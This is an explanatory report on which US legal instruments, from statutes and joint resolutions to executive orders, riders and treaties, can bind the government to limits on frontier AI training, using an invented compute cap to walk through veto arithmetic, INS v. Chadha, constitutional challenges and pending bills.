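# Who can legally bind a government to limits on AI: statutes, resolutions, executive orders and treaties

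## What it means for a government to be legally bound

Proposals to limit artificial intelligence (AI) can take the form of bills, legislative resolutions, presidential orders, agency rules, treaties or joint statements by heads of government. Any of these can contain the same rule, such as a ban on training AI models above a certain size. If the ban is in a statute, it is law for the whole country until the legislature changes it, whereas a ban in a summit communiqué normally creates no legal duty for anyone, including the leaders who signed it.

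A measure is legally binding when it creates a duty under valid law, whether or not anyone can enforce that duty in court. A political commitment is a promise that a government or leader intends to keep but that creates no legal duty. The accord that President Donald Trump signed in September 2026 with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other AI companies is a political commitment. It is voluntary and deals largely with safety audits by people inside and outside the firms, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. A company that skipped its audit would face bad press and perhaps the president's anger, but the accord gives courts no grounds to act.

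### Three senses of binding a government

A legislature can bind the executive, a government can try to bind its successors, and a state can bind itself toward other states. A measure that achieves one of these may not achieve the others.

Under the separation of powers in the US Constitution, Congress makes law, the president carries it out, and the courts decide cases. Because the president must carry out the statutes, a valid statute binds him and the departments under him. If Congress forbade the Department of Defense to train AI models above a given size, a presidential order could not lift the prohibition. A statute cannot override a power that the Constitution gives to the president alone, however, and presidents do claim such powers. In 1973 Richard Nixon vetoed a bill that would have abolished the top two posts in the federal budget office. He argued in his message to Congress, a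 case study in the National Archives' *The Presidential Veto and Congressional Veto Override Process*, that only a president may remove executive officers.

In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court restated the rule that one Congress cannot bind a later Congress, which stays free to repeal the earlier statute, modify it, or exempt new laws from it. An 1871 act provides that repealing a criminal statute does not cancel penalties already incurred unless the repealing act does so "expressly". In 2010 Congress reduced the penalties for crack cocaine but wrote nothing express about people who had offended before the change and were still awaiting sentence. The Court gave them the lighter penalties anyway, because the 2010 Congress's intention was plain enough by implication. The 1871 Congress therefore could not even dictate the wording its successors had to use. *Legislative Entrenchment*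 (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) challenges the rule against binding later legislatures but concedes that the Court treats it as an axiom. Under this rule, a clause in an AI statute that forbade the statute's repeal would not stop a later Congress from repealing it.

An earlier government can sometimes make it expensive for a later one to change course. Fed Circuit Blog's *United States v. Winstar Corp* summarises a 1996 case about firms in a regulated industry. The government had promised them favourable regulatory treatment, and in return they had taken on liabilities that threatened to fall on the government as insurer. Congress then changed the law, and the agencies could no longer keep the promise. The Court left the new law standing but held the government liable in damages for breach of contract. Protecting a rule itself from an ordinary later majority takes a constitutional amendment,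 which three-quarters of the states must ratify.

The party to an international agreement is the state, not the government in office. A new president therefore inherits existing international obligations, including those he campaigned against, until the country lawfully withdraws from them.

Most AI bills bind private companies rather than the government. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for requiring developers of the most advanced models to adopt a framework for managing risk. Under such a law, the duty would fall on companies like OpenAI or Google, and the government would enforce it. Whether the law would also cover a model that a federal agency trained for itself would depend on how Congress drafted it.

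### From bill to law

Both houses of Congress, the House of Representatives and the Senate, must pass a bill in the same words and then send it to the president, a step called presentment. He has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill or veto it by returning it with his objections. As the National Constitution Center explains, Congress can then rewrite the bill to meet the objections, or override the veto by passing the bill again with at least two-thirds of each house, which makes it law without his signature. Nixon vetoed the 1973 bill, and the attempt to override his veto failed.

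If the president does nothing for ten days while Congress is in session, the bill becomes law without his signature. If Congress has adjourned in a way that prevents him from returning the bill, it fails without his signature, and Congress cannot override this "pocket veto". Which adjournments qualify is still disputed. The Supreme Court ruled in 1938 that a three-day break by one house did not, because that house could appoint an agent to receive the president's message, but several recent presidents have claimed pocket vetoes even where an agent was waiting. The dispute affects any bill Congress passes in the last days of a session.

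James Madison foresaw that Congress might try to avoid the president by calling a bill a "resolution" or an "order". The Constitution prevents this by requiring that any measure meant to have the force of law go to the president, whatever it is called. The exception is proposed constitutional amendments, which go to the states. Resolutions that are not meant to become law do not have to go to the president.

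A statute that limits the executive branch normally needs the president's signature. A president who does not want to be bound can veto the bill, and Congress can then enact it only with a two-thirds vote in both houses.

### Domestic and international law

Domestic law is the law inside one country. Its legislature makes it, its courts apply it, and its police and agencies can compel obedience. International law governs relations between states, and a state takes on most of its international duties by agreeing to them. No world legislature can impose a treaty on an unwilling country, and an international court can generally hear a dispute only if the states on both sides have accepted its jurisdiction. A wronged state is often left with protest, sanctions, or suspending its own side of the bargain. (Not every written promise between governments is binding even in this sense; international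 law has its own tests for that.)

A government can be bound under international law but not under its own domestic law. Suppose the United States ratified a treaty limiting AI training and Congress later passed a statute permitting what the treaty forbade. American judges would apply the later statute, but the United States would still be in breach toward its treaty partners, because a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse breaking a treaty. A treaty can also bind the country internationally while American courts decline to apply it until Congress passes a statute to carry it out.

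### Four questions for every instrument

The differences between a statute, an order and a treaty come out when one puts the same questions to each.

- **Who must consent to it?** The answer may be one person, two houses and a president, or several foreign governments.
- **Whom does it bind?** A measure may reach federal agencies, private companies, later governments, the state as a whole, or nobody.
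- **Who can enforce it?** This may be a prosecutor, an agency, a private person with the right to sue, or another state. Sometimes there is no one.
- **Who can undo it?** It matters whether this takes a new statute or only a new signature.

A law can be legally binding even when nobody enforces it. In 2024 Congress passed a statute that barred app stores from carrying the video app TikTok unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the statute in January 2025, but within days President Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce it. The statute had left enforcement to the attorney general, so nobody else could enforce it, and the app stores went back to offering TikTok while the prohibition was still valid law.

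Executive Order 14110 failed in the opposite way. President Joe Biden issued it in October 2023, and among other things it required developers to report very large training runs to the government. The reporting duty drew on the Defense Production Act, a statute with penalties for companies that refuse to supply information, so the government could enforce it. But a president can cancel a predecessor's executive order without a vote in Congress, and Trump rescinded this one soon after he returned to office, as WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reported.

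### Frontier AI and the compute cap

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, but *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no agreed definition. Some people compare a model with the best existing ones, some ask whether it could endanger public safety, and some dismiss the term as hype. These approaches are little help to a developer who must know before starting work whether a law applies, so legislators have turned to numerical criteria.

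Developers train a model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations that gradually adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. The total is the model's training compute, and the usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. For a language model a common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments in the training text. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A compute threshold is a number of this kind, above which a legal rule applies.

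The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and adds duties for its developer. Biden's executive order set its reporting threshold at 10^26. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the European threshold as in force and the American one as revoked. Even so, 10^26 had become something of a standard for extra scrutiny by 2025, when *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposed going beyond reporting and allowing only developers who submit to oversight to train potentially risky frontier systems.

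The running example is a deliberately simple, invented rule of that stricter sort, called the compute cap: *nobody, federal agencies included, may train a model with more than 10^26 operations without a federal licence.* Because it applies to both companies and the government, it raises the ordinary problem of regulating an industry and the less common problem of a government restraining itself.

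Biden's order also covered cloud providers with computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running constantly at exactly that speed would reach the cap of 10^26 operations in just under twelve days. Real clusters run well below their peak speed, so they would take longer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such figures, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Its estimates for some other models are above the cap, and for others below it.

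| Model | Estimated training compute (operations) | Multiple of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 1.5 |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | about 5 |

Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and Epoch AI still listed its training run as the largest known in September 2026, although Epoch estimates that the training compute of frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. At that pace, a leading run one year after Grok 4 would use about 2.5 × 10^27 operations, 25 times the cap. Companies have probably kept building larger models but published less about them. Such secrecy would make it hard for a regulator to apply a licensing rule. For example, Epoch thinks Claude Opus 4 took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations to train, a range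 too wide for an outsider to tell whether the model would have needed a licence.

Regulators like compute as a measure because developers can estimate it before training begins and data centre operators may be able to check it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) acknowledges these strengths but finds that compute predicts risk poorly, because it doesn't account for how people use a model, and that better algorithms keep making any fixed threshold out of date. The report would use a threshold, if at all, as an easy first filter. Developers can also get around a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller existing model or by letting a model do more computing each time it answers. *Beyond Training* suggests that heavy computing at the answering stage might let a model trained with 10^24 operations reach a capability that once took 10^26. Existing rules also rely on the total the developer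 reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares three jurisdictions and finds that none has an independent technical means of verifying reported compute, so a legally valid licensing law could still depend on companies reporting honestly.

### The position in December 2026

In early December 2026 no federal statute capped frontier training. The outgoing Republican Congress had declined to pass restrictions on AI, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Democrats had won both houses in November and were to take over in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) put their margins at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Several bills on frontier models were circulating, some with sponsors from both parties, but none had consensus support.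 Any of them would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto, and Democrats would hold less than two-thirds of the seats in both. Trump had repeatedly dismissed mandatory rules. He wrote in a September post that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

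## Statutes and joint resolutions

Congress could enact the compute cap as a bill or a joint resolution. Both houses must pass either one in the same words and present it to the president. Once it becomes law, it has the force of a statute. A bill opens with "Be it enacted" and a joint resolution with "Resolved". By custom, Congress writes general legislation as bills and keeps joint resolutions for single matters, such as declaring war, authorising military force, or funding the government for a few weeks when the annual budget is late. Congress also uses joint resolutions to cancel agency rules.

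Joint resolutions are stronger than the word "resolution" suggests. Congress authorised the war in Iraq by joint resolution in October 2002. The first Trump administration cited that resolution in 2020 to justify killing an Iranian general in Baghdad, and it stayed in force until Congress repealed it through the annual defence act in December 2025.

The exception is a joint resolution that proposes a constitutional amendment. Trump could not veto an amendment capping AI training, but its supporters would need two-thirds of each house, the same majority that overrides a veto, and it would have no legal force until 38 states ratified it.

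### Commands, findings and "sense of Congress"

Much of the text in an enacted law imposes no legal obligations. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), that would halt building until Congress passes legislation that protects the public from AI. Section 2 contains findings, the facts and opinions that Congress gives as its reasons. In the draft that the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders published as *AI Data Center Moratorium*, the findings include a call from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for a prohibition on superintelligence. Section 3 contains the moratorium. If the bill became law, a company that started building a new AI data centre would violate section 3, but a company that kept trying to build superintelligence in its existing data centres would not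 violate the law, because findings impose no obligations.

Statements of policy ("it is the policy of the United States to...") and "sense of Congress" clauses ("it is the sense of Congress that developers should...") are equally weak as commands. Even a list of "rights" can be unenforceable. A 1975 statute declared that people with developmental disabilities had a right to appropriate treatment, and residents of a Pennsylvania institution sued to enforce it. In *Pennhurst State School v. Halderman* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the section expressed only a preference and placed no duty on the states. Binding provisions usually state what a particular person or agency "shall" or "may not" do, and often set a penalty.

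Judges consult a statute's findings when an operative section is ambiguous, and government lawyers cite them to show that Congress had a reason to act. The wording of findings in an AI bill therefore matters, but a finding that large training runs are dangerous does not by itself impose a compute cap.

### The votes for a compute cap in the new Congress

Democrats will hold the House by 260 seats to 173, according to CBS News' *After recount, Democrat Jake Johnson flips Minnesota House seat in major upset*. Two Louisiana seats were still undecided in early December, with run-offs on the 12th. Democrats have a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). The 56 include Sanders and other independents who sit with the Democrats.

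Suppose every Democrat votes for the compute cap and every Republican votes against it. The cap passes the House easily. In the Senate, Republicans can filibuster, which means holding up the bill by refusing to end debate, and overcoming a filibuster takes 60 votes. If the Senate passed the cap and Trump vetoed it, Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override the veto. With everyone voting, that is 290 representatives and 67 senators.

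| Vote | Needed | Democratic seats | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | none |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass the Senate | 51 | 56 | none |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Winning both Louisiana run-offs would cut the House shortfall to 28. An override would otherwise need votes from about one in six House Republicans and one in four Senate Republicans. Absences lower the number of votes needed for an override, because the Constitution requires two-thirds of those voting. If seven senators were absent, 62 votes would be enough. Absences do not lower the number needed to end a filibuster, because the Senate's rule requires three-fifths of all sitting senators.

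These figures assume more support for the cap than it is likely to get. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) noted that lawmakers had struggled to agree even on much milder AI rules, and some Democrats would probably vote no.

While Trump is president, the veto is a larger obstacle to a cap on AI than the filibuster. A cap with the 67 Senate votes needed to override a veto would already have the 60 needed to end a filibuster. Senate Democrats could abolish the filibuster by majority vote, but that would help them only with bills Trump was willing to sign. Shortly before the election, he told an interviewer that he would become "Mr. Veto" and then at some point "probably make deals", according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). He has sounded less open to a deal on AI. In a September speech to the United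 Nations, quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he promised to encourage superintelligence and not to rein it in.

Congress can avoid the filibuster through budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending measures that needs only a simple majority. The rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, so they would probably exclude a licensing requirement for AI training. The president can veto a reconciliation bill like any other bill.

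Congress overrode one of Trump's ten first-term vetoes, that of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2021, by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. That act contained the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which organised federal support for AI research. A federal AI statute has therefore already become law over Trump's veto, although he objected to other parts of the package. The vote came in the last days of that term and concerned a bill that sets military pay, so it is a poor guide to how Republicans would vote on a bill that only capped compute.

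### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most restrictive AI bill before the outgoing Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, goes well beyond the compute cap, combining a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

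The pause covers systems trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations, a tenth of the compute cap's threshold. Counting both kinds of operation stops a developer from avoiding the rule by switching from floating-point to integer arithmetic. All six models in the earlier table would have exceeded the pause's threshold, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year.

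During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. Models already on the market could apparently stay there without updates. The pause would start at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, as Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

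Under this ending condition, leaving the department empty would prolong the pause, so a president who wanted AI development to resume would have to nominate a secretary, win Senate confirmation, hire staff and issue rules. By contrast, a president who opposes a regulatory statute can often weaken it by leaving the agency's posts empty. Courts might have to decide what "fully staffed" means, since a department can have vacancies for years, and developers and the government would have strong reasons to read the phrase differently.

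The permanent ban applies to AI that either exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or is capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, said "match or exceed" in the first criterion. That wording would have included a system that equalled people in every domain without surpassing them, which the first criterion in the bill as introduced does not. The bill would also restrict systems that could help to create superintelligence.

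People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, and others could be banned from the AI industry for ten years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. In a statement reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors compare the prison terms with existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

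The sponsors also want the bill to make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. If Congress enacted that only as a statement of policy, a president who favoured such talks could cite it, but it would not force an unwilling president to negotiate.

Neither version had moved past its first committee, Commerce in the Senate and Oversight in the House. Both will lapse when the outgoing Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce them under new numbers. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the original sponsors, wants Democrats to take up the pause and the ban on their first day in control.

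### Testing bills and chip exports

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill in September 2025 that uses the same threshold as the compute cap, 10^26 operations. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a programme that tests advanced systems for dangerous behaviour, and a developer that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. The largest AI companies could treat these fines as a business cost unless the department set them much higher, whereas executives could not avoid the prison terms in the Sanders and Casar bill by paying. Hawley's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and, like the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House, will lapse in January unless Congress enacts it first.

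Bills on chip exports would restrict who abroad may buy the processors that large training runs need, without limiting domestic training. The Senate's AI OVERWATCH Act has sponsors from both parties. LegiScan's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) records that it was introduced on 30 April 2026 and referred to the Banking Committee. A House version would let Congress review and block licences for selling advanced chips to China and other rivals, much as it reviews arms sales. Such a law would constrain chipmakers and the officials who grant licences. An American company could still train a model with 10^27 operations in Texas, but a developer in Shanghai, whom a domestic training cap would not reach, might find the necessary chips harder to get.

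Supporters of chip controls have tried to pass them through the annual defence authorization act, which sets military policy and which Congress has passed every year since 1961. Members seldom vote down the whole act because they dislike one provision, and presidents rarely veto it. But a provision in an early version may not reach the final act. In 2025 the Senate's text for fiscal 2026 included the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China. Negotiators for the two houses dropped it from the final act that December. The chip-export provisions proposed for the fiscal 2027 act must get through the same negotiation, and they have no legal force unless they are in the text that both houses pass and send to the president.

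### Spending riders

The Constitution lets the government spend money only as Congress appropriates it by law. A spending rider is a condition attached to that money, usually worded "none of the funds made available by this Act may be used to...". Since 2011 such a rider has stopped NASA from working directly with China without special authorisation. An official who breaks a rider can face discipline under the Antideficiency Act, and a knowing and wilful violation is a crime that carries up to two years in prison.

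For the compute cap, Congress could pass an appropriations rider that forbids the Departments of Defense and Energy to spend their funds on training a model with more than 10^26 operations. Neither department could then use those funds to train such a model itself or pay a contractor to do it. The rider would not affect a run that OpenAI or Google paid for with its own money, so it would implement very little of the cap beyond the limits on federal agencies.

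A rider also leaves the underlying law in place. Since December 2014 Congress has barred the Justice Department from spending money to prevent states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016) a federal appeals court held that the department therefore could not prosecute people who fully complied with those laws. The judges warned that marijuana was still illegal under federal law, and that if Congress restored the money, prosecutors could charge people for what they had done in the meantime.

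Riders usually lapse after a year because the acts that contain them fund a single fiscal year, from 1 October to 30 September. Courts and government auditors presume that a condition in such an act expires when the fiscal year ends unless Congress clearly made it permanent, typically with the word "hereafter". Congress can renew a rider indefinitely, as it has done with the marijuana rider for more than a decade, but each renewal takes another vote.

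Appropriations riders have a political advantage because they are attached to bills the president needs. NPR counts the 12 annual appropriations bills among the legislation that Democrats and Republicans will have to pass together. If Trump vetoed one over an AI rider, he would withhold money from his own departments. But Democrats would share the blame for any shutdown, and they would still need four Republican votes to end a filibuster. A narrow rider on the government's own training runs seems more likely to become law than the full cap.

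### Constitutional limits on an AI statute

A compute cap that became law would face challenges in court, the most basic being that Congress had no power to pass it. Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists, and the one that fits best here is the power to regulate commerce among the states. A challenger could argue that a training run is a calculation inside one building and becomes commerce only when somebody sells the model. The Supreme Court drew a similar line in *United States v. Lopez* (1995), when it struck down a federal ban on carrying guns near schools because carrying a gun there is not an economic activity.

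*Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) is much closer to AI training. The Court let Congress forbid people to grow marijuana at home for their own medical use because all such growing combined could affect the national market. A frontier training run uses chips and equipment from many states and usually leads to a product that the developer sells nationwide. In 2012 the Court held that the commerce power does not let Congress make people buy health insurance, but the cap forbids an activity rather than requiring a purchase. This challenge would probably fail, even if the company kept the model for its own use.

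The free-speech argument is more serious. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Developers can argue that a model's weights, its trained parameters, are also information, and that a law against creating them restricts speech. The government can reply that the cap regulates an industrial process by its size, whatever the model expresses. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges accepted that code can be speech but held that the order targeted what the program did when run.

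If courts took the same view of the cap, they would apply intermediate scrutiny, the test the Supreme Court used when it upheld the TikTok statute. The government would have to show that the cap serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Evidence that larger training runs are more dangerous would then matter a great deal. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* would help the challengers because it described a weak relation between compute and risk.

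Licensing is harder for the government to defend, because courts are especially suspicious of laws that require an official's permission to speak. A law banning publication of a finished model's weights would be more open to a free-speech challenge than a limit on training, since publication looks much more like speech. The Supreme Court has not decided whether weights are speech. In a 2025 case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage, to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

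A third way to challenge a statute is to argue that Congress has handed over too much of its own power. Congress may let an agency fill in the details of a law if the statute gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court last struck down statutes for lacking one in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the challengers objected to charges on telephone companies that pay for a fund subsidising service in poor and rural areas, because Congress had let the Federal Communications Commission set the amount without a fixed ceiling. The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three, holding that Congress had given enough guidance by specifying whom the fund should serve and what kinds of service it should pay for.

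The annual change to the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill would probably pass this test if the statute specifies what the threshold is meant to achieve. The prison terms would not necessarily make it fail. In *Touby v. United States* (1991) the Court let the attorney general temporarily add new drugs to the list of illegal ones, under criteria Congress had written, even though people could go to prison as a result. The one-sentence compute cap sets a precise threshold, but its weakness is that it doesn't specify which agency grants licences or who should get one. A drafter could fix this by naming the agency and requiring it to refuse a licence where training would pose an unreasonable risk to public safety. The Court has accepted looser standards, including the "public interest" in broadcasting.

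Criminal laws must also be clear enough for people to know what they forbid. A developer can estimate before training whether a run will pass 10^26 operations, but it is much harder to predict whether the model will exceed human performance "in most domains". A defendant facing 20 years in prison would certainly argue that this standard is too vague. The recklessness requirement helps the government answer that argument, because prosecutors would have to prove that the defendant consciously ignored a substantial risk.

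### Repealing the law

Under the rule that *Dorsey* restated, no wording would protect the cap from a later Congress. Chief Justice John Marshall accepted in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) that a legislature may repeal any general law its predecessor could pass. In that case, Georgia's legislature had sold a vast tract of land after nearly all of the members who voted for the sale took bribes, and the next legislature cancelled the sale. Marshall held that Georgia could not take the land back from buyers who had since bought it without knowing about the bribes. A licence to train a model would probably not give its holder similar protection, because regulatory permits normally depend on the law that created them.

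An 1890 act of Congress "perpetually" dedicated land in Washington as a public park. When a later Congress approved a fire station there, the neighbours sued because they had paid extra for land beside a park. In *Reichelderfer v. Quinn* (1932), the Supreme Court allowed the fire station because the Congress of 1890 could not impose its will on its successors.

In practice repeal is hard, because a repeal bill faces the same filibuster and veto as any other. If Congress enacted the cap, 41 senators could keep it in force by refusing to end debate on a repeal. A president who supported the cap could also veto the repeal, and 34 senators would be enough to sustain the veto. Repeal can fail even when one party holds the presidency and both houses, as Republicans did in July 2017. They had promised for seven years to repeal Barack Obama's health-care law, and they used reconciliation, which requires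 only a simple majority in the Senate. The Senate still rejected a last attempt to repeal parts of the law, by 51 votes to 49.

Drafters can give up this protection by adding a sunset clause, which sets a date for the law to expire. Supporters of the cap would then need a new majority to keep it past that date. Such a clause can win votes from members who doubt that a limit of 10^26 will still make sense in five years.

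Opponents who cannot repeal a law can try to cut off its funding. Since 1992 a rider on spending bills has stopped the federal firearms bureau from processing applications from people with felony convictions to restore their gun rights. The statute that let them apply remained in force, and in *United States v. Bean* (2002) the Supreme Court held that the bureau's failure to process an application was not a refusal that a court could review. For the compute cap, the effect would depend on what Congress declined to fund. A rider that blocked spending on prosecutions would leave developers free to ignore the cap while the rider lasted. If a rider instead stopped the licensing office from handling applications, the cap would become a complete ban, because nobody could get the licence the law requires.

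## Concurrent and simple resolutions

Congress can also pass resolutions that never go to the president, so Trump could not veto them. A concurrent resolution must pass both houses, and a simple resolution must pass only one. Neither has the force of law, so if House Democrats passed a resolution in January 2027 calling for the compute cap, developers would not have to change their plans.

### What these resolutions bind

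The Congressional Research Service's *Bills, Resolutions, Nominations, and Treaties* (2025) explains that concurrent and simple resolutions bind Congress itself. Each house uses simple resolutions to adopt its rules, fill its committees and discipline its members. The two houses use concurrent resolutions for business they share, such as joint sessions and the budget resolution. The budget resolution sets totals for spending and revenue, and members can raise procedural objections to later bills that exceed them. It also makes reconciliation possible but does not release any money.

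A house can undo its own resolution by passing another. In May 2026, the House Rules Committee's *H. Res. 1274* (2026) listed a resolution to nullify one section of an earlier House resolution.

Resolutions can affect people outside Congress through investigations. A committee takes its authority from its house's rules or from the resolution that created it, and many committees can order a company executive to testify or hand over documents. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court held that a house may compel testimony that helps it legislate. Refusing to comply can be a crime, although the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. A committee could therefore demand OpenAI's records of a training run, but it could not order OpenAI to stop the run.

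### *INS v. Chadha*

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court limited what Congress can do without the president. Under the immigration law of the time, the attorney general could suspend the deportation of someone who had lived in the country for at least seven years, had good character and would suffer extreme hardship if deported. He had to report each suspension to Congress, and either house could cancel it by resolution, a power known as a legislative veto.

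Jagdish Rai Chadha, a Kenyan-born student with a British passport, had overstayed his visa. An immigration judge suspended his deportation in June 1974. Eighteen months later, the House, days before its deadline to act, passed a resolution cancelling the suspensions for Chadha and five other people. Members had no printed text, held no debate and took no recorded vote. The House did not send the resolution to the Senate or the president, but an immigration judge ordered Chadha's deportation because of it.

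The Court held the veto unconstitutional by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the majority, first considered whether the House had legislated, whatever it called its action. The test was whether the resolution had the purpose and effect of altering the legal rights, duties and relations of people outside the legislative branch. The resolution met this test because it required the attorney general to deport Chadha, who could otherwise have stayed.

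Legislation must pass both houses and be presented to the president, and Burger listed the few exceptions that let one house act alone with legal force. The House can impeach officials, and the Senate can try them, approve appointments and consent to treaties. Each house can also settle certain internal matters, but those decisions bind only that house. Cancelling Chadha's suspension fitted none of these exceptions.

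The veto's defenders pointed out that Congress had reserved it in a properly enacted statute. Burger answered that a statute cannot amend the Constitution's procedure for making law. Once Congress had delegated the decision to the attorney general, it had to abide by his decisions until it changed the law.

Justice Lewis Powell agreed that Chadha should win but wanted a narrower ruling. He thought the House had acted like a court by judging six individuals, and he worried that the majority's reasoning would invalidate vetoes in hundreds of statutes. The majority cited a count of 295 such procedures in laws passed between 1932 and 1975.

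In dissent, Justice Byron White argued that modern government needs broad delegation and that the veto let Congress delegate without losing control. Without it, he wrote, Congress must either write the details itself or give up much of its power over them. His objection has some force for AI, because Congress has good reason to let an agency update a compute threshold. The majority did not dispute that the veto was useful, but held that convenience did not justify skipping the steps the Constitution requires.

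### A training pause and a threshold veto

Suppose both houses pass a concurrent resolution declaring that nobody may train a model with more than 10^26 operations. It would claim to impose a duty on companies and federal agencies, which are outside Congress, so under *Chadha* it would have to go to the president. Otherwise it would have no legal effect on them. Congress could validly resolve that developers *should* pause, because that would not change anyone's legal duties.

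Congress cannot cancel an agency's compute threshold by concurrent resolution without presenting the resolution to the president, even if an earlier statute, signed by the president, says it can. For example, an agency might use its power under such a statute to set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and both houses might then vote to cancel it. A company planning a run of 10^27 operations needed a licence before the vote and would not need one afterwards. The resolution requires presentment because it would change the company's legal position, and the president's signature on the earlier statute does not count as presentment of the resolution.

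*Chadha* concerned a veto by one house. Two weeks later, in *Process Gas Consumers Group v. Consumer Energy Council* (1983), the Court extended the result to two-house vetoes by affirming, without a full opinion, a ruling against such a veto over the Federal Trade Commission's rules. The agency's compute threshold would therefore stay in force despite the vote.

The agency would probably also keep its power to set new thresholds. In *Chadha*, the Court removed the veto but left intact the attorney general's power to suspend deportations. *Alaska Airlines v. Brock* (1987) confirmed that the rest of a statute survives the loss of a legislative veto unless Congress would not have enacted it without one. Members who voted for an AI agency only because they could overrule it might therefore lose that check while the agency kept its power. To prevent this, a drafter could provide that the agency's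 power ends if a court strikes down the veto. A drafter could also delay each new threshold by, say, 60 days to give Congress time to pass a law against it.

### Joint resolutions of disapproval

After *Chadha*, Congress rewrote several legislative vetoes as joint resolutions of disapproval, which go to the president for signature or veto. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 had let Congress end an emergency declared by the president through a concurrent resolution, but in 1985 Congress amended it to require a joint resolution. Senators cannot filibuster a resolution to end an emergency.

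In February 2019 Trump declared an emergency at the southern border to get more money for a wall than Congress had given him. Both houses voted to end the emergency, and he vetoed their resolution.

| Vote in 2019 | For | Against | Needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, 26 February | 245 | 182 | 214 | Passed |
| Senate, 14 March | 59 | 41 | 51 | Passed |
| House override, 26 March | 248 | 181 | 286 | Failed by 38 |

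If the 1976 procedure had been valid, the first two votes would have ended the emergency. Congress voted again that autumn to end it, by 54 to 41 in the Senate and 236 to 174 in the House. Trump vetoed that resolution too, and the Senate's vote to override him, 53 to 36, fell seven short. Presidents seldom sign a measure cancelling their own decisions, so Congress usually needs two-thirds of both houses to cancel one.

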